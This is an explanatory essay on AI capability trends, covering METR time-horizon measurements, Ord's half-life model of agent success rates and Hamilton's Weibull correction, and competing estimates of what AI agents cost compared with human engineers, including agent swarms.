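| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 20% |

The gains are largest where an answer depends on a long calculation and smallest where it depends more on knowing facts. OpenAI also asked people to compare answers to open-ended requests. The raters strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, for data analysis, programming and maths, but not for some ordinary-language tasks. This is roughly the pattern Ord describes, with some spillover into untrained subjects. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI didn't say which subjects it trained on, and because extra thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned.

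Khatri and colleagues found that as their models improved on the practice problems, they also improved on AIME questions from outside the training set. But when the researchers used small batches, scores on outside tests stopped rising while scores on problems like the training ones kept climbing. Larger batches avoided this, and larger models and longer answers seemed to as well. The tests were mostly about maths, so they show transfer to new problems rather than to new fields.

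Amodei's expectation that RL will generalise once it covers enough kinds of task is still hard to check, because a company that adds training in a new field will score better there whether or not anything transfers from the old ones. For Grok 4, xAI widened its RL from mainly maths and programming to "many more domains", which took a massive data collection effort. A developer can broaden its models' abilities this way, but it has to find checkable tasks for each field, and some fields have few.

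## Whether AI agents' success rates fall at a fixed rate as tasks get longer

Someone deciding whether to give work to an AI agent usually needs to know more than its 50% time horizon, such as how often it will succeed on a task twice as long, or how short a task must be for it to succeed 99 times in 100. In May 2025, Ord proposed a rule for calculating both from the time horizon alone. Stakenborg used the same rule to estimate that an agent with a one-hour horizon needs 256 attempts at an eight-hour task. In February 2026, Ord accepted that the rule was probably wrong, because agents do better than it predicts on long tasks and worse on short ones.

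### How METR measures time horizons

Ord worked from data that Kwa, West and colleagues published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the study in which METR introduced the time horizon. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 take a person less than a minute, 97 take from one minute to about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that the researchers rated at eight hours each.

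| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

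To measure the tasks' length, METR timed people with relevant experience, mostly outside professionals who earned bonuses for finishing and for working fast. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, but the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

They then ran 13 models about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. Their formula can be rearranged as

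p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time and T50 is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, T50 was 59 minutes. Across models released since 2019, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

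### Horizons since the first study

Horizons have grown faster since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If horizons had doubled every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a year before Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about three hours. Twelve hours implies a doubling about every three months.

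The twelve-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time over that year could have been between two and five months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months and attributes it to METR's original plot, but the original paper's long-run figure was seven months. Four months is closer to the pace since 2024.

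METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Cotra explains that Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the suite, and that METR had often guessed how long the longest tasks would take humans. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite also had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on such contests.

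The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. METR leaves out people who failed at a task when it calculates the task's length, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. We can therefore be fairly confident that horizons are growing quickly, but much less confident about whether a particular model's horizon is two hours or three.

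In November 2026, METR published a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tasks take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### A half-life for AI agents

Ord's rule uses the simplest model in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. He assumed that an agent's hazard rate, or chance of failing in the next moment, stays the same throughout a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

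S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Radioactive atoms also decay at a fixed rate, so Ord called the 50% horizon the agent's half-life. In his formula, as in METR's horizons, a task's length is the time a human takes to complete it.

An agent's success rate would fall at a fixed rate as tasks get longer if each task consisted of many steps, the agent had to get every step right, and its chance of failing at one step did not depend on the others. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes two-hour tasks half the time. If such a task consists of twelve ten-minute steps, the agent must get each step right 94.4% of the time, because 0.944 to the twelfth power is about 0.5. A four-hour task has 24 such steps, so the agent's chance of completing it falls to 25%. The size of the steps doesn't matter, since five-minute steps with a 97.2% success rate give the same results.

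Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks of one length will succeed on 81% of tasks twice as long, and one that succeeds on 10% will succeed on only 1%. Similarly, an agent with a 50% chance of getting a day's work right has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day project, because it has to get both days right.

The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same formula:

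Tp = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T50 | For an agent with a two-hour T50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 39 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 1.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 10 seconds |

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three equally long stretches of work, its chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. This is why the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the 50% horizon.

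Ord's formula predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which would be 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's figure was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the two close enough given the noise in the data, but METR had taken the 15 minutes from its own fitted curve, so he was comparing one curve with another. The difference was an early hint of the problem with his model, since a ratio below 0.32 means that success falls off sooner on short tasks than it would at a constant hazard rate.

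Still, Ord had good reasons to start with this model. He judged that it fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also explained why METR's 80% horizons had doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizons. In this model, halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

Ord also tentatively concluded that agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes, because under a constant hazard rate one failed step ruins the whole task. METR's records only partly support this. Kwa and colleagues reviewed a sample of failed runs and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting work without checking it. The later model was better at changing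 course, although the tasks it failed were also harder.

### Hamilton's correction

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises during the task, like that of a machine part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has completed the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

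Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model he tested, which persuaded Ord. A better fit alone would not have done so, because a more flexible curve always fits the data at least as well. On 4 February 2026 Ord published a correction, writing that Hamilton's approach "sees further through that lens than I did". Ord put k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for the people METR had tested. Hamilton put it between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models.

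The table compares an agent with a two-hour horizon under the two formulas. The last column shows a person with the same horizon, using the human value of k.

| Task length | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Agent with k = 0.6 | Person with k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 96% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
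| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Suppose an agent that succeeds at half of two-hour tasks is halfway through a four-hour task and hasn't failed. Under Ord's original model, its chance of finishing is 50%, the same as on a new two-hour task. If k is 0.6, its chance is 70%.

This makes long tasks look much more feasible. An agent with a one-hour horizon would need about eleven attempts on average to complete an eight-hour task, instead of Stakenborg's 256. But high reliability becomes harder to achieve. The 99% horizon falls from about 1/70 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,200. For the agent with a two-hour horizon, that is a drop from 1.7 minutes to 6 seconds.

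These figures depend heavily on k. If k is 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the two-hour agent has a 27% chance of completing a four-hour task, and its 99% horizon is about 1/110 of its 50% horizon. Both figures are much closer to Ord's original numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a k of about 0.8. The evidence therefore supports Hamilton's finding that k is below 1 more strongly than it supports any single value.

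The value of k did not differ noticeably between newer and older models. Newer models improved because the hazard rate fell by about the same factor at every stage of a task. If that continues, the 99% horizon will remain the same fraction of the 50% horizon as both grow. With a seven-month doubling time, the best agents would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time in about three and a half years if the hazard rate is constant, and in about six years if k is 0.6. With a four-month doubling time, it would take two years and nearly three and a half years, respectively.

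Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. Its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was ordinary, as we would expect if it had a lower k, closer to the human value. Yet its estimated k was similar to that of other agents. He suspected that there was too little data on any one model to tell whether its k differed from the others'.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling hazard rate may not mean that agents get more reliable as they work. METR compared success rates on short tasks with success rates on different, longer tasks. These rates don't show when an agent went wrong within a task, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Ord raised this possibility in his original essay.

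Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent's half-life is eight hours on the easy tasks and 45 minutes on the hard ones. The hazard rate is constant within each group. Averaged over both groups, the agent succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 37% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks, much like the Weibull curve with a k of 0.6. The average hazard rate falls because the agent fails most hard tasks early, so the attempts still under way are increasingly on easy tasks. Easy tasks account for about 84% of its successes at two hours and nearly all of them at eight.

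METR has evidence that tasks do differ this much. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task and METR had run each task six times, as it now does, only about 3% of the tasks would have produced the same result in all six runs.

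In the data from Kwa and colleagues, when one model did better on a task than the task's length would predict, other models usually did too, with an average correlation of 0.40.

Mixed difficulty therefore probably explains at least part of the falling hazard rate. It also means that a 50% success rate can come from an agent that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest, in which case retrying doesn't help. A user who learns which tasks the agent can do could get reliable work from it at lengths well beyond its 99% horizon, but a user who can't tell faces the full risk of failure each time.

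Researchers could find out how much of the effect comes from mixed difficulty by testing agents on longer and longer versions of the same task, or by recording where each run went wrong. A hazard rate that still fell within single tasks would be much better evidence that agents correct themselves as they go.

### Whether people are better at long tasks

Ord noticed in his first essay that human success rates fell more slowly than his model predicted. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would put them at about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their success rate was above 20%. Hamilton's estimate of 0.37 for k fits this well, since it gives a success rate of 22% for that eightfold increase in task length.

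One explanation is that people are better at noticing and repairing earlier mistakes. If so, an AI agent with the same two-hour horizon as a person would be more dependable on tasks of a few minutes but less likely to finish a two-day project. Ord thought this could point to a notable inefficiency in current AI systems.

But the human figure also has a mixing problem. Each agent's curve describes a single model, while the human curve pools many people of differing skill. The weaker ones tend to fail early, so the successes on long tasks come mostly from the stronger ones. The average hazard rate would then fall even if each person's were constant. Ord pointed this out too, and some of the gap between 0.6 and 0.37 may therefore come from comparing a single model with a group of people.

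METR's way of timing people may distort the comparison further. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that the testers had an eight-hour limit and that METR counted only the times of those who persisted and succeeded. If only the quickest people finish a difficult task, METR will record it as short even though most people fail it. This would lower the human success rate on apparently short tasks and flatten the curve. After February 2026, Ord still thought there was "some important gap" between people and agents. That seems likely, but a fair test would need the same person to attempt many tasks of different lengths.

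### What agents can do 99% of the time

Hamilton also compared his Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic one. Both have two adjustable parameters and fit the data about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. The choice between them hardly matters for tasks near the 50% horizon. With the average slope from METR's original tasks, the log-logistic curve gives the two-hour agent a 35% chance on a four-hour task, the same as the Weibull curve with a k of 0.6.

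The two curves diverge on very short tasks. Halving the length of such a task cuts the failure rate by about a third on this Weibull curve and by about 45% on the log-logistic one. The difference builds up over the roughly ten halvings between a two-hour task and one of a few seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. The gap depends on the model and the slope, and the round figures used here make it about sixfold (6 seconds for the Weibull and 36 for the log-logistic). The invented mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a 99% horizon of a little over a minute.

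Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing any data. He concludes that the 99% horizon is "deeply uncertain", and adds that much useful work requires at least 99% reliability. He is right about the uncertainty, because METR has data on few tasks at which agents almost always succeed. Every estimate of the 99% horizon therefore extrapolates a curve well beyond the range where the data can be used to test it.

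More testing could help, but METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and such tasks are hard to design and time. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If the two-hour agent attempted 100 one-minute tasks, the Weibull curve predicts about four failures and the log-logistic curve one or two, so three tasks with wrong answer keys would be enough to make the wrong curve fit better.

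People don't reach 99% on METR's shortest tasks either. They failed 13 of 249 attempts at tasks of under a minute, or about 5%. METR's decision tasks allowed only one choice, but a person who picks the wrong file from a list will often notice the mistake and go back. In ordinary work, whether an agent can be trusted depends on what happens after an error, which success rates on isolated tasks don't measure.

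### Other kinds of work

Ord had left open whether his model would hold beyond METR's tasks. METR extended its measurements to other benchmarks in July 2025, but these provide little evidence about how success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that only an overall score is published for most benchmarks, which isn't enough to estimate both the time horizon and the slope of the success curve. In those cases, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks.

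When METR could estimate how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer, it sometimes found that length hardly mattered. On METR's own tasks, each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if this multiplier was below 1.28 for more than half the models. Long tasks on such a benchmark are barely harder for an agent than short ones, so the agent has no meaningful half-life. On the benchmarks METR kept, horizons also grew exponentially, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

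Even METR's own tasks don't get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises smoothly with the time humans need. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily outside that range. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 98% of two-minute tasks but only 71% of half-hour ones, whereas Fithian found almost no change in difficulty across that range. A Weibull curve with a single k can't reproduce a flat stretch followed by a steep one either. The flat stretch also means that a model can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

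Real work is usually messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as whether the situation was new or whether it changed in real time. The average task had about three of these features, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Among tasks of similar length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. However, success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, so messiness seemed to lower performance without slowing its growth.

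Company data suggest that the shift can be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, because Naam based it on the models' scores on a general index, not on METR's direct tests. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If that continues, it would count against the idea that messiness shortens horizons without slowing their growth.

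METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, Newsroom America reports, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Ord's half-life describes such failures poorly. If an agent can't tell what makes an evaluation useful, its failure isn't a mistake at one step among many, and a shorter version of the task wouldn't necessarily be easier for it.

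## Whether AI agents' costs are rising relative to human labour

An AI agent's time horizon measures how long a task it can finish half the time, but not how much the attempt costs. When Ord asked people in 2025 how that cost was changing, some assumed that the cost per task was staying the same as tasks got longer, so that an hour of human work was getting exponentially cheaper to replace. Others assumed that the cost per task was growing exponentially along with task length. Most people, including Ord, had little idea whether using an agent for an hour's software engineering cost cents or hundreds of dollars.

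Ord had some reason to expect a large increase in AI agents' costs relative to human labour. By his figures, in the seven years after GPT-2, the leading models grew 4,000-fold in parameters and about 100,000-fold in tokens produced per task. Over the same period, the tasks they could do went from a few seconds of human work to a few hours, an increase of only a few thousand-fold. Researchers also found huge savings, so these figures don't show whether the cost of doing work that takes a human an hour rose. If it did, METR's trend in time horizons would partly reflect lavish spending. Ord compares that to Formula 1, which shows what is possible with cars but not what is practical.

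### Reading an hourly cost off METR's chart

Ord first asked METR how much it had spent testing each model. METR explained that the totals would be misleading. It wants to know the best a model can do at any price, so it lets the agent run until the results stop improving, and sometimes for much longer. The total therefore depends partly on how cautious the testers were.

METR had published a more useful chart on its page about GPT-5. It shows the time horizon that each agent reaches at each level of spending per task, with both axes logarithmic. If C is the spending, T the horizon in human hours and h the hourly cost, then T = C/h, which on logarithmic axes becomes

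log T = log C − log h

Every hourly cost is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper ones lie further to the left. For each agent, Ord drew the leftmost of these lines that still touched its curve. The point where they touch, which he calls the sweet spot, is where the agent works most cheaply. Here is how that would look for an invented agent:

| Spending per task | Time horizon | Hourly cost |
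|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30 minutes | $2 |
| $2 | 2 hours | $1 |
| $8 | 4 hours | $2 |
| $80 | 5 hours | $16 |

This agent's sweet spot is $2 a task. Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing returns set in, but they set in earlier, when the benefit of an extra dollar starts to fall. At the sweet spot, that benefit has fallen to the average benefit per dollar spent so far. This imprecision doesn't affect his dollar figures.

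Ord also marked where each curve levels off, since METR's published horizons come from that part. He chose the point where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and doubling the spending lengthens it by about 7%. The invented agent reaches this saturation point at around $8, because the next tenfold increase in spending takes its horizon only from four hours to five. Ord admits that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but on METR's chart the point falls roughly where the curves look flat.

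### From 40 cents to $350 an hour

On METR's chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour at best. All the agents cost less than that at their sweet spots, but the gap closes quickly further along their curves.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | |
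| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3 | Its full 1.5-hour horizon | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | 1.5-hour task | $120 | $180 |

On these figures, handling tasks 2.7 times as long with GPT-5 cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon, o3 cost nearly three times as much as the engineer and failed half the time. Ord adds that this is an especially poor bargain when a failed attempt does more harm than no attempt.

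He then found that agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points, although he called the sweet-spot correlation weak. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that some models' costs were already close to those of humans. If so, companies would reach each new time horizon well before customers could afford it, and practical use of agents would fall further behind METR's trend.

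Ord suspected that his cost figures for OpenAI's reasoning models were several times too high. The models looked much more expensive than those from Anthropic and xAI, and METR had only estimated their prices, using those of the older o1. If the true costs were five times lower, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 would cost $24 on two-hour tasks, so neither would be near the human price. METR's page for GPT-5.1-Codex has a similar chart that counts tokens instead of dollars. The gap between OpenAI's models and the others is smaller there, which supports Ord's suspicion, but the chart still shows the correlation between horizon and cost.

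Ord also had few models to work with. Some submitted their answers only at the last moment, so their curves jumped at the end and the flat part was hard to locate. He did not plot hourly cost against release date, though he said a better analysis should. The chart can therefore show that agents with longer horizons cost more per hour, but not how quickly the hourly cost is rising over time. He hoped METR would do the analysis properly.

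### The Redwood reanalysis

A reanalysis published by Redwood Research in 2026 reached the opposite conclusion. It calculates the cost of each run by multiplying the number of tokens the agent used, taken from METR's records, by the model's price. It then divides that by the human cost of the same task in METR's data. For each model, it reports the median ratio for successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the length of the model's 50% time horizon.

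For current leading models, the median ratio of agent cost to human cost is about 3%. It shows no upward trend as time horizons lengthen from minutes to hours, and it doesn't depend much on the range of task lengths included. Among successful runs, longer tasks had lower cost ratios than shorter ones. The author doesn't conclude that agents are more efficient on long tasks, because they pass few of them and probably pass the ones that happen to be cheap.

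A further test asks how quickly horizons would have grown if users had refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. For tasks of length t, the chance of getting an affordable success is

p(pass and affordable) = p(pass) × p(affordable, given a pass)

The author fitted a separate curve to each factor because longer tasks are harder to pass, but successes on them are more often affordable. A model's affordable horizon is the longest task for which the product of the factors is at least 50%. At a cap of 1/32 of the human cost, a user would pay at most $3.75 for an agent to do an hour of work that costs $120 from an engineer.

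| Cap on spending | Most a user would pay for a two-hour task |
|---|---|
| Human cost | $240 |
| 1/4 of human cost | $60 |
| 1/8 | $30 |
| 1/32 | $7.50 |

The affordable horizon doubled about every three months under every cap the author applied, and also with no cap, with estimates from 3.0 to 3.3 months. Requiring an 80% success rate gave 2.8 to 3.1 months. This is the most direct evidence against Ord's conclusion, because a tight cap should have slowed the growth in horizons if higher spending had driven it.

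The tightest cap, 1/32 of human cost, leaves fewer models in the comparison. That is 3.1%, almost the same as the typical ratio near the horizon, so for a typical model the cap would rule out about half of the successes there. Some expensive models, the ones Ord was most concerned about, have no affordable horizon at that level and drop out of the trend. The result therefore shows that a buyer who always chose the cheaper models would have seen progress just as fast, which matters more to most buyers than whether every model stayed cheap.

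### Why the two estimates differ

Most of the disagreement over agents' costs comes from which figures Ord divided to calculate them. The spending on METR's chart is the most an agent may use on any one task, and most runs finish well below that limit. Ord treated the limit as the price of a task at the agent's time horizon.

Suppose ten tasks cost an agent $1 each and an eleventh costs $10. To complete all of them, the user has to set a limit of $10 per task, but the total bill is only $20, or about $1.80 per task. Dividing the $10 limit by the length of a typical task would greatly overstate the hourly cost.

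A second mismatch makes the problem worse, because METR fits one curve to tasks of every length. An extra success on a very long task therefore raises the horizon, even if the task is much longer than the horizon. In METR's updated data for GPT-5, raising the spending limit above $10 mainly adds successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours, which push the fitted horizon from about two hours towards three and a half. According to the reanalysis, Ord's method divides the price of passing a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

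That mismatch in lengths would by itself inflate the hourly cost by a factor of only 2.5 (4/1.6). The rest of the inflation comes from using the spending limit needed for the most expensive successes instead of the cost of a typical success. GPT-5's median cost for a successful run on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, but under Ord's method the limit must exceed $10 for the horizon to reach that range.

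Across all the models, the method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times as high as the median for successful runs near the horizon. The reanalysis didn't reproduce Ord's saturation points exactly, and instead used the limit at which a model reaches 95% of its full horizon. It also compared the results with the median, which barely reflects the few very expensive runs that can make up most of a bill. The overstatement is probably smaller for someone paying for many tasks, but it would have to be far smaller for Ord's figures to hold. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a false trend or hide a real one.

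The other large correction is to the prices. With newer data and prices, Ord's method gives costs of $5 to $59 an hour at the models' full horizons. Even the most expensive agent costs less than half as much as the engineer, and the $350 figure for o3 no longer holds. Ord had correctly identified the prices as the weak point, and his finding that costs rose with time horizons relied heavily on the two models METR had priced as if they were o1.

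Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis but doesn't seem to have published a reply. In his February thread with Tremlett, he had warned that the problem of rising inference spending might barely show up in a benchmark that ignores cost, like METR's. The capped trends were designed to reveal that problem but showed no sign of it, at least on METR's tasks.

### How far the 3% figure can be trusted

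The reanalysis has its own weaknesses, most obviously that it counts only successful runs. Customers also pay for failed runs, and a stuck agent may keep spending until it reaches its limit. When the author included failed runs, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they failed, and hardly changed for most other models. These three were all early reasoning models, so including failures didn't produce an upward trend.

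The figures above give a rough upper limit on GPT-5's cost relative to an engineer's. An engineer would charge $180 for a task of an hour and a half. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, costing $1.29 when it succeeds and a full $10 when it fails. Each attempt then costs $5.65 on average and each success $11.29, which is about 6% of the human price, twice the headline ratio but still very low.

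This assumes that someone can recognise a failure and that trying again works. If the agent always fails on the same half of the tasks, as METR's data partly suggest, the engineer has to do that half. If checking each result also takes the engineer 15 minutes, at a cost of $30, the average task costs $5.65 for the agent, $30 for checking and $90 for the tasks the engineer does, or about $126. The customer saves 30% instead of 97%. Nearly all the remaining cost is human labour, so making the agent more reliable would save this customer far more than making its tokens cheaper.

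The prices in the reanalysis are estimates too. METR's records give the total number of tokens for each run without separating those the model read from those it wrote, which cost several times as much. The author used a simple average of the two prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenRouter charged $6 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, twice Anthropic's own prices, so the average was $18. The true cost would have been 1.7 times the estimate if the agent had only written tokens, and less than half the estimate if 90% of the tokens had been read. Errors of this size could move a 3% ratio to between 1.4% and 5%, but not near 100%. They would affect the trend only if they had changed steadily from one model to the next. The author compared the estimates with METR's exact costs for a few tasks and found them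 reasonable.

METR also ran different models in different agent software, which it says makes their costs hard to compare. Ord couldn't find data that kept the software the same, but argues that software differences would have to change costs many times over to hide a trend. He is probably right, although steadily better software could hide some growth in what the models themselves consume. But METR told the agents to complete the tasks, not to save money, so careful users might pay less than METR recorded.

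The reanalysis covers models whose time horizons range from minutes to hours, so it can't rule out an earlier rise. Multiplying Ord's two growth figures suggests that computation per task has grown about 400 million-fold since GPT-2, if models use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters, and chips have become cheaper. But even if these changes removed 99.9% of the increase, the cost of a task would have grown 400,000-fold while task length grew a few thousand-fold. The cost of replacing an hour of human work may therefore have risen sharply from a very low starting point before levelling off. In that case, Ord would be right about the seven-year period as a whole, though not about the recent models he examined.

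Nearly all this evidence comes from METR's tasks, most of them in software, and companies may have trained their models on similar ones. Costs can differ in other fields. SciUniverse is a set of 92 tasks in which a model operates a partly automated laboratory, for example by preparing samples or running instruments. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best pass rate, at 45.3%, and cost $40.61 per task. Counting the failures, that is about $90 for each task completed. A worker who charged $120 an hour would be cheaper on any task that took them less than 45 minutes. We can't calculate a cost ratio without knowing how long the tasks take a person, but we have no reason to assume it is 3%.

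### Whether AI gains from tokens as people gain from time

In 2026 Ord asked more generally whether an AI benefits as much from ten times as many tokens as a person does from ten times as long. If it does, the ratio of AI to human cost stays the same as tasks get longer. If a task ten times as long takes 10^a times as many tokens, and the price per token doesn't change, the ratio is multiplied by 10^(a − 1), so it rises tenfold when a is 2.

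The two kinds of evidence give very different values for the exponent *a*. In AISI's comparison of successful runs, described earlier, a task ten times as long needed five to ten times as many tokens. That implies an *a* between 0.7 and 1, so the cost ratio would stay level or fall by as much as half over that tenfold increase. On the curve Ord read for GPT-5, spending had to rise 25-fold to lengthen the horizon 2.7 times, which implies an *a* above 3.

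These figures measure different things. AISI used the cheapest successful run on each task, so its figure measures how much work a longer task needs when the agent can do it. Ord's curve measures how much a bigger budget helps one model near the limit of its ability, where extra tokens mostly go to tasks it will fail anyway. Ord's figure roughly describes the situation of a customer with a fixed model and a task slightly beyond it, while AISI's is closer to that of someone who waits for a better model before attempting longer tasks.

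People may have an advantage over AI on a single open-ended problem. In the METR chart mentioned earlier, human researchers improved along a steeper line than the models did. METR's horizon chart can't show whether people have this advantage, because its human line is straight by definition.

Tillman expects AI to get better at using large budgets, by managing long working notes better and by having several agents work together. If he is right, companies will have more reason to spend well over 3% of what a human would cost, and average costs could rise relative to human labour because buyers choose to pay more. That wouldn't mean that the work AI already does had become more expensive.

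### Paying for speed with groups of agents

Swarms, which are groups of agents working on one task, are a clear case of paying more for the same work. Ord wrote about them in 2026, after OpenAI had produced two large and very capable swarms, one with 1,200 agents. He regards them as a new form of inference scaling. Clark reports that in the results Ord analysed, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four needed about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time.

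Economists use a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ, to describe a similar loss in teams of people. A swarm of N agents, each using the same number of tokens, performs about as well as one agent using N^λ times as many. If adding agents were as good as giving one agent more tokens, λ would be 1. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is as good as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. A swarm that matches a single agent's result finishes N^λ times as fast but uses N^(1 − λ) times as many tokens in total.

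The table applies this to a job that a single agent does at 3% of the human price. The figures for larger swarms depend on λ staying the same at any size, which nobody has established.

| Agents | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Share of human price, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.7 | Share of human price, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 1 | 3% |
| 4 | 2 | 6% | 2.6 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 30% | 25 | 12% |
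| 1,000 | 32 | 95% | 126 | 24% |

At the lower value of λ, a thousand agents would cost almost as much as a single engineer for the same job, but they would finish 32 times sooner than one agent. For work that urgent, it is fairer to compare them with a team of engineers, who also become less efficient as the team grows. Clark says swarms behave much like human teams in this respect. If the two have the same λ, finishing a job sooner raises the cost of agents and of people by the same factor, so the agents would still cost 3% of what the people would.

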